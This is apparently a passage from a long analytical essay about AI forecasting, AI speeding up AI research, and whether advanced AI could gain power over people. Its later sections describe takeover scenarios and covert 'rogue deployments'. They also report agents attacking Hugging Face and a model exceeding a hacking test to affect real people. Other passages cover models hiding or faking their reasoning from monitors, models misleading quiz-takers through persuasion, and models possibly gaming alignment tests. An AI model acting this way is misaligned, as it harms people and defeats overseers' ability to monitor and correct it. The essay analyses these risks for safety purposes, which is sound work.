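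AI and human forecasters both failed to predict the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later identified its biggest mistake as not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. One question can't measure forecasting skill, but much of this error was avoidable. An equally intelligent forecaster who had seen Alpöge's work in early November would have given a far higher number.

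Evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz for money while a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for a particular answer. The human persuaders earned more if they succeeded. Claude was more persuasive than they were, whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and the people it misled earned less.

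Those people were acting against their interests without knowing it. The human persuaders were ordinary people and only a small payment was at stake, so the study doesn't show that Claude would beat a skilled salesperson or fraudster, or get someone to give up their savings. Still, the model dates from 2024 and was already more persuasive than the typical person.

### Whether judgement is catching up

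A third view is that judgement lags behind checkable skills but improves along with them. METR's ratings of evaluation design support this, since models moved from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. Litt's experience also supports it, because his description of what models could not do in number theory was out of date within months. The TASTE scores neither support nor contradict it, because almost all the models scored close to chance and 92 pairs are too few to detect slow progress. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

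Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move towards this kind of testing. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Each result needs expert graders, who are expensive and disagree with each other, so nobody has a long series of scores like the one for time horizons.

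A more decisive test would judge research choices by their results. A funder could ask experts and an AI to choose separately from the same hundred proposals, fund every proposal that either picked, and have reviewers assess the finished work without knowing who chose it. Even then, the reviewers might need years to see which results mattered.

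## AI research that speeds up AI research

AI research combines programming with scientific discovery. A better AI model can help its developers build the next one, whereas a better cancer drug doesn't help chemists find another much faster. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion relies on AI helping to build better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines "recursive self-improvement" as an AI designing and developing its own successor without people, and says "we are not there yet".

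I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once AI could design better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it might not. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may keep slowing even as the AI researchers get better.

### A model of the loop

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half as much computation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did in 2019 had fallen 700-fold by 2026. By that measure, S doubled about every nine months. Let E be the total research effort up to now. In suitable units,

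S = E^r

Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, explains r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research each month. But doubling S requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. The AI puts in that effort twice as fast, so the time needed changes by a factor of

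2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 6 months, the model gives these results:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 2.4 months | 2.2 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 20 months | 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. If r stays above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time. No real system could achieve this, so the model can describe only a limited period of acceleration. The value of r may also fall as the easier improvements run out.

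Whether progress accelerates depends on r, not on the starting speed. If r were 0.7, each doubling would take 1.35 times as long as the last. Having twice as many chips would halve the time each doubling takes, but it wouldn't change that ratio. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. AI can therefore make a lab much faster without starting an intelligence explosion.

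### How large is r?

Davidson's central estimate of r is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58% chance that it is above 1, in which case the loop speeds up rather than slows down.

Estimates from past research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models also fall on both sides of 1. Researchers have to estimate from poor records how much effort went into each improvement. Counting papers misses ideas that came from other fields, while counting a company's own staff misses the academics whose work it used. The estimates come from a time when people did the research, and AI may run into diminishing returns at a different rate.

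Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that the feedback from AI automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A reader on LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five lab employees, and that the formal presentation could make the forecast look better supported than it is.

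Cunningham and colleagues use a different measure, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, 9% compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, while 15% compounds to 4 times. By this estimate, the gain per point was still too small in September 2026 for progress to sustain its own acceleration, but it had been rising.

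### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast AI research is moving comes from METR, which investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

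METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that it rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimates that growth sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

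METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

Another possible cause is the arrival of "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Epoch AI found that these models made an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But Anthropic was already selling reasoning models well before October 2025, so their arrival explains the earlier acceleration better than the one METR measured.

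Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and METR writes that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other companies speed up their own work. METR added that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence supports the claim that progress accelerated, but concluding that AI caused most of the acceleration depends heavily on trusting METR's judgement.

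METR does not seem to have simply found what it expected, since Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Anthropic's own estimates were also close to METR's, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, though Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low.

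Even if the pace did double, the result covers only tasks with clear goals. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve quickly at such "narrow" tasks without improving as much at the broader work that most of the economy needs. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

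### What the companies measured

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how their own staff use AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. An AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. At least 90% of the work involved collaboration with AI or a higher level of automation, but Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

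凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. Claude may have overrated its own role. Its share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress, because one good idea can matter more than many routine tasks.

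OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The tenth of researchers who used agents most went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar growth rate across OpenAI's researchers.

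These numbers measure how much work the company gives to agents, not how much faster it makes discoveries. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, and writes that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

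Anthropic's figures on code have a similar weakness. In June, it reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Anthropic also has a more direct measure, which tests how much faster each new model can make a piece of training code run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. That task has an exact score, and AI is strongest at work of that kind.

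### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that most AI research resembles the part of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest. Mathematicians who want understanding may gain little from solutions to a long list of unrelated problems, but AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. They can use a method that works even if nobody understands why.

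He also thinks that much progress in AI comes from combining existing ideas and patiently trying variations. His example is the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because the main ingredients were already known. A system that can draw on the whole literature and try thousands of combinations might have found it sooner.

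The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without those abilities. If AI research needs them even less than mathematics does, their absence may not hold that research back much.

Patel is right that companies can measure many of the results they care about, but measuring them takes far more time and computing power than checking a proof. One program checked even the Riemann proof in under half an hour, while training a leading AI model takes months and a huge number of chips. Researchers can test an idea on a small model first, but some ideas that help small models may not help large ones. AI research therefore has a clear test of success, which helped make AlphaZero's training possible, but often lacks the quick,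 low-compute trials that training also relied on.

### Computing, data and taste

If experiments need scarce chips, a million AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting. This is a form of Amdahl's law, though how strongly it applies depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

effort = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of research labour, from people and AI together, K is the computing power available for experiments, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose L and K both start at 1, and AI then increases L while K stays the same:

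| How easily labour replaces computing | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 30 | None |
| Moderately (ρ close to 0) | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| With difficulty (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

In the last row, even unlimited labour can only double the research effort, so the feedback loop would soon run out.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted formulas of this kind to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their basic version suggested that labour could easily replace computing. A version that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to test ideas on leading models suggested the opposite. The data therefore can't establish whether a shortage of computing would prevent an intelligence explosion.

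Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubled pace of progress that METR found to estimate how much faster the researchers must have become. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Progress in AI comes from both better software and more training computation. If each used to contribute half and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Using the middle row of the table, Cotra estimates that this would take roughly nine times as much labour. She settles on about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain.

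On these assumptions, the last row of the table can't be right, because its limit of 2 would prevent software progress from tripling. But a different split between labour and computing would raise that limit, and METR's range includes smaller accelerations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

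Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the researcher Ege Erdil and others suggesting that a lack of high-quality data could slow progress too. They also cite the reply that most improvements in algorithms let a model learn more from the data it already has. Models could write more of their own practice problems, but mainly where a program can check the answers.

A lab that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them, so good research taste can partly make up for scarce computing power. The TASTE results suggest that AI's research taste is still weak. If that weakness lasts, companies will have plenty of AI labour but still depend on a few people to decide how to use it. The shortage of chips will matter less if AI develops good taste.

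### When might AI replace AI researchers?

METR's investigation led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says a company has a "superhuman AI researcher" once it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of anyone on the team, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, everyone on the team thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

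Erdil expects a longer wait. He gave his forecasts on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
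| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

These forecasters disagree less about the next two years than one would expect from the dates 2027 and 2040. Erdil gives an enormous change a substantial chance, 20%, and Lifland and colleagues think there is a considerable chance that it will take longer.

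Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one METR reported.

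The team has also overestimated the pace of progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. They have revised their forecasts quickly as evidence arrived, which is reasonable, but it means their latest date is likely to change again.

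Companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the labs, how the labs split their spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If algorithms kept improving faster while computing power for experiments barely grew, Erdil's forecast of 2040 would be much harder to defend. The forecasts for 2027 would look too early if AI labour kept multiplying but algorithms improved no faster than before.

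## Whether these abilities would give an AI power over people

Even if the earliest forecasts are right and AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, it might still have very little power, in the sense of being able to get its way when people object. For example, a brilliant AI that only answers questions on one disconnected computer has less power than the mayor of a small town.

### The steps from skill to power

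Four things have to happen before AI gives anyone, or anything, power over everyone else:

1. Skill: the AI, or whoever holds it, exceeds human experts at work that matters.
2. Access: it can reach computers, money and tools, and has the computing power to run many copies.
3. Aim: it pursues something that people would resist if they understood it.
4. Failed defence: people, with their own AI tools, don't stop it in time.

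The chance that all four steps happen is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. An estimate of 90% for every step gives about 66% overall, and 50% for every step gives about 6%. The steps affect each other, because a more skilled AI can get access more easily and is harder to stop.

Programming, hacking and science help mainly with access and with overcoming people's defences:

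| Skill | Getting access and resources | Overcoming people's defences |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Earning money; running more copies on the same chips | Writing the software that people depend on |
| Hacking | Reaching systems that nobody opened to it | Disabling or avoiding the systems that watch it |
| Science | Better chips, energy and products to sell | New weapons, or defences against existing ones |

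None of these skills gives an AI an aim that people would resist. The usual argument for expecting such an aim is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that controlling the universe would also help her find romance, but is so difficult that it would be absurd to try. Her reply is weaker for an AI that could take control much more easily than a person could, and she accepts that it is an open question how much easier it would be.

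An AI can also act against people's wishes without wanting power. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden flag from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual hacking safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

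Some AI agents may already have enough access to cause trouble. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing. Keeping one going against determined opposition would be much harder.

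### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI no smarter than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of it. He sets aside why AIs would turn against people and asks whether they would win if they did. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works on safety policy at Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

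He imagines an AI, built around 2036, that can do anything a person can do by working remotely. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run the finished model for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times as many workers as Google had, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

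Current figures give a much smaller number of copies. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, or one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. At the computing rate he assumed for each copy, that much computation could run about 160,000 copies for a year. But a model that uses 100 billion of its settings for each token and writes 50 tokens a second needs only about 10¹³ calculations a second, which would allow 1.6 million copies. Companies don't publish these details for their newest models, so the true number of copies could easily be ten times higher or lower.

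Prices give another rough estimate of how many copies could run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy test network cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, running one copy continuously costs about $96,000 a year, so $10 billion would pay for about 100,000 copies for a year. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same budget would pay for about 430 million copies in six years. That would reach Karnofsky's number in 2032, four years before his date.

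Each copy can also work more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee, and often works much faster. But today's models are not the all-round remote workers that Karnofsky imagined, and they still fall short of what Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

People could try to switch the AIs off. Karnofsky thinks this would hinder the AIs but probably wouldn't stop them, because they could hide their activity on a company's servers or recruit people to rent computers for them. Keeping the number of AIs small might not help much either, since one that escaped could pay for more copies of itself. He calls these scenarios speculative, and they depend on his starting assumption that the AIs would cooperate with each other.

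### Abilities that no human has

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expect a superintelligence to have abilities that no person or organisation has, and their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) doesn't rely on numbers. They think people today can no more guess what a superintelligence would use against them than an Aztec watching the first Spanish ships arrive could have guessed what guns would do. They also compare the contest to a chess game against a top program, which you can expect to lose even though you can't predict the program's moves.

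*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) makes the same comparison, asking whether people, who increasingly lose games to AI, would also lose to it in the real world. Chess is a misleading guide because both sides start with equal pieces. A decent amateur with a full set of pieces would beat the best program playing with only a king and pawns. People start with control of the armies, power stations and off switches, so an AI would need enough extra skill to overcome that advantage.

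Nobody knows how skilled an AI would have to be in these fields to gain power over people. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can help find something that generations of specialists missed, but it required no experiments. Developing new technology usually requires experiments, which take time and might alert people. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than human scientists do.

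A shortage of chips would therefore weaken Karnofsky's argument more than Yudkowsky and Soares's, since a single superintelligence might be enough for theirs. Slow experiments would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument more. Karnofsky's argument also relies on less guesswork, because people already have the skills he describes and anyone can estimate the number of copies.

### Organisations with tools

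Grace objects that humans are powerful because of their societies, not their individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of his time. We therefore shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann to build a new weapon alone.

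The people opposing an AI would also have tools, including other AI. An AI that makes pictures is much faster than an artist from 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with the latest software. Grace expects these tools to shrink the AI's advantage most in large, important tasks, where the time a person spends operating a tool matters little.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) think that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Karnofsky's version avoids the point about individual intelligence because he is describing an AI society. Even today, $10 billion would pay for about as many copies of an AI as the Manhattan Project had workers. Most of those workers built and ran factories, though, which software can't do without robots. Grace herself thinks AIs would probably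 be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating.

A reader of her essay responded to the point about tools by suggesting that two AIs working together would beat a person working with an AI. This has already happened in chess, where a human partner no longer helps, but people still seem to add a lot in work that requires judgement.

Grace also compares AI with corporations, which pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do far more than any individual, yet haven't destroyed humanity. She acknowledges that corporations differ from AI in that they consist of people, who can refuse to go along with a harmful plan.

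### Ability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is how far it can change the world. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of many jobs (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For example, a company could let an agent draft payments but not send them, however good the agent is at accounting. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they think safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation, because greater capability doesn't automatically bring greater power.

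The distinction is correct, but it protects people only if they withhold power from AI. The same article argues that the pursuit of profit and the race between the US and China will push organisations past the obstacles that would slow AI's spread. If one company has a person approve every payment and its rival doesn't, the rival will be faster and cheaper until something goes wrong. AI companies have given their agents a great deal of access, and some agents have taken access that nobody gave them, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

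Grace also points out that if an AI's owners keep everything it earns, being good at its job doesn't make the AI itself richer. This holds as long as the owners can tell what it is doing with their computers and accounts.

### Factories, energy and people

An AI also depends on people to mine metals, make chips, repair power lines and replace broken servers. If it destroyed or disabled humanity too soon, it would stop working within months or even days. Better software can't remove this dependence quickly, because building mines, factories and robots takes years.

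An AI's dependence on people for physical work is a strong reason to doubt that it could soon do without them, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could control them, since dictators also depend on farmers and engineers. Karnofsky expects AIs to begin by paying, persuading or threatening people to do physical work for them. The dependence would also shrink as companies built more robots and automated more factories, which they have good commercial reasons to do.

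### Many competing AIs

More than one AI would probably have these abilities. If several companies have models of similar strength, people could use some of them to watch the others, and an AI that tried to seize power would face opponents as skilled as itself.

Karnofsky replies that this helps only if the AIs don't cooperate against people. OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, which suggests that a company shouldn't rely on one copy of a model to report another. The attack is poor evidence that rival companies' models would cooperate against people, because the agents were all working for one company on similar tasks.

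More AI on both sides doesn't guarantee safety. AI can help defenders against hacking, but only if people install the fixes. Competition may also tempt companies to give their agents more freedom than they otherwise would.

People may get some warning before any serious attempt at a takeover. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they think they can win. Aaronson complains that whenever AI does something alarming, sceptics name something else it hasn't done yet. But the incidents of summer 2026 had some effect. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

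### When people hold the advantage

If a company or government had far better AI than everyone else, the people in charge could give the AI harmful aims, even if it had none of its own, along with the chips, money and access to pursue them. A government also has police, soldiers and the power to make laws.

At present, a general who wants to seize power needs the cooperation of soldiers, and a dishonest executive needs that of engineers and accountants. Any of these people might refuse or talk to a journalist. AI that did their jobs would remove much of that protection, and with it one of the main differences between AI and Grace's corporations.

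Some companies already have models that others lack. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models.

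The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't test models they can't use. But some of the models' abilities are public, since Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude for the Riemann proof.

One option under debate is to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only products that rely on them, for example in science or mathematics. This would make the models harder for criminals to misuse. But the companies would have abilities that nobody else had, and fewer outsiders could check what the models do. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees fear that executives will put profits first.

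Anthropic reportedly knew about the weakness in current encryption for more than a month before the public did. Another company or a spy agency might have kept the discovery secret and used it. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival may have been short, though, because OpenAI found the weakness too.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models acting on unwanted aims as low as of July. The first claim in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic had previously rated the risk of such harm "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary.

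Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

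The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on the models' limited abilities.

An AI that is safe because its abilities are limited stays safe only while they remain limited, just as a locked medicine cabinet protects a toddler only until the child learns to open it. If a model were safe because it was not disposed to cause harm, making it more capable would not necessarily make it dangerous.

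AI abilities are growing quickly relative to the time it takes to review them. Anthropic's report covered models as of 15 July, and METR published its review on 20 October. If Anthropic's models followed METR's trend, in which time horizons double every 3.6 months, their horizons would have grown about 1.8-fold between those dates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

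It is also becoming harder to show that a model's abilities are limited. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not establish an upper limit. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices in an open-ended research task. If models' judgement improves, that reassurance will disappear too. Anthropic says one limitation of its own assessment is that abilities and behaviour could change suddenly with scale.

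Companies would then have to rely on the models' aims or on monitoring. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. One researcher told her that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Cotra writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on the companies' alignment tests.
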